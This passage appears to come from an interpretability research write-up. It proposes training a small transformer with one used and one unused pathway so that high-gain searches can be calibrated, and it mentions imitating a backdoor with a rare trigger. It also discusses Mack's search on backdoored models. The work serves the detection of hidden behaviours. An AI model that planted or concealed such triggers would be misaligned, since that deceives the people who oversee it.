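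This false alarm is built into the network, so it doesn't show how often training produces such pathways. Researchers could learn more by training a small transformer on two tasks with separate vocabularies, identifying the directions each task uses, and then continuing training on the first task alone. The second task's pathway would then be unused but might still have a high gain. If it stayed among the most amplified directions after long training, high gain would be poor evidence of current use. If its gain fell quickly, gain would track use more closely than the mathematics requires, at least in that kind of network.

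Researchers could use the same network to calibrate the four tests of ordinary use in the previous section. They would know which pathway should pass and which should fail, so they could measure each test's error rate. They could also imitate a backdoor by adding a trigger that activates the second pathway on, say, one input in 10,000.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs a high-gain search on a trained transformer with one pathway known to be used and another known to be unused. Mack's search on backdoored models comes fairly close, because the planted responses were inactive on the prompt used for the search. But both responses had triggers that activated them without intervention, and Mack knew only the behaviours, not the directions the models used to produce them.
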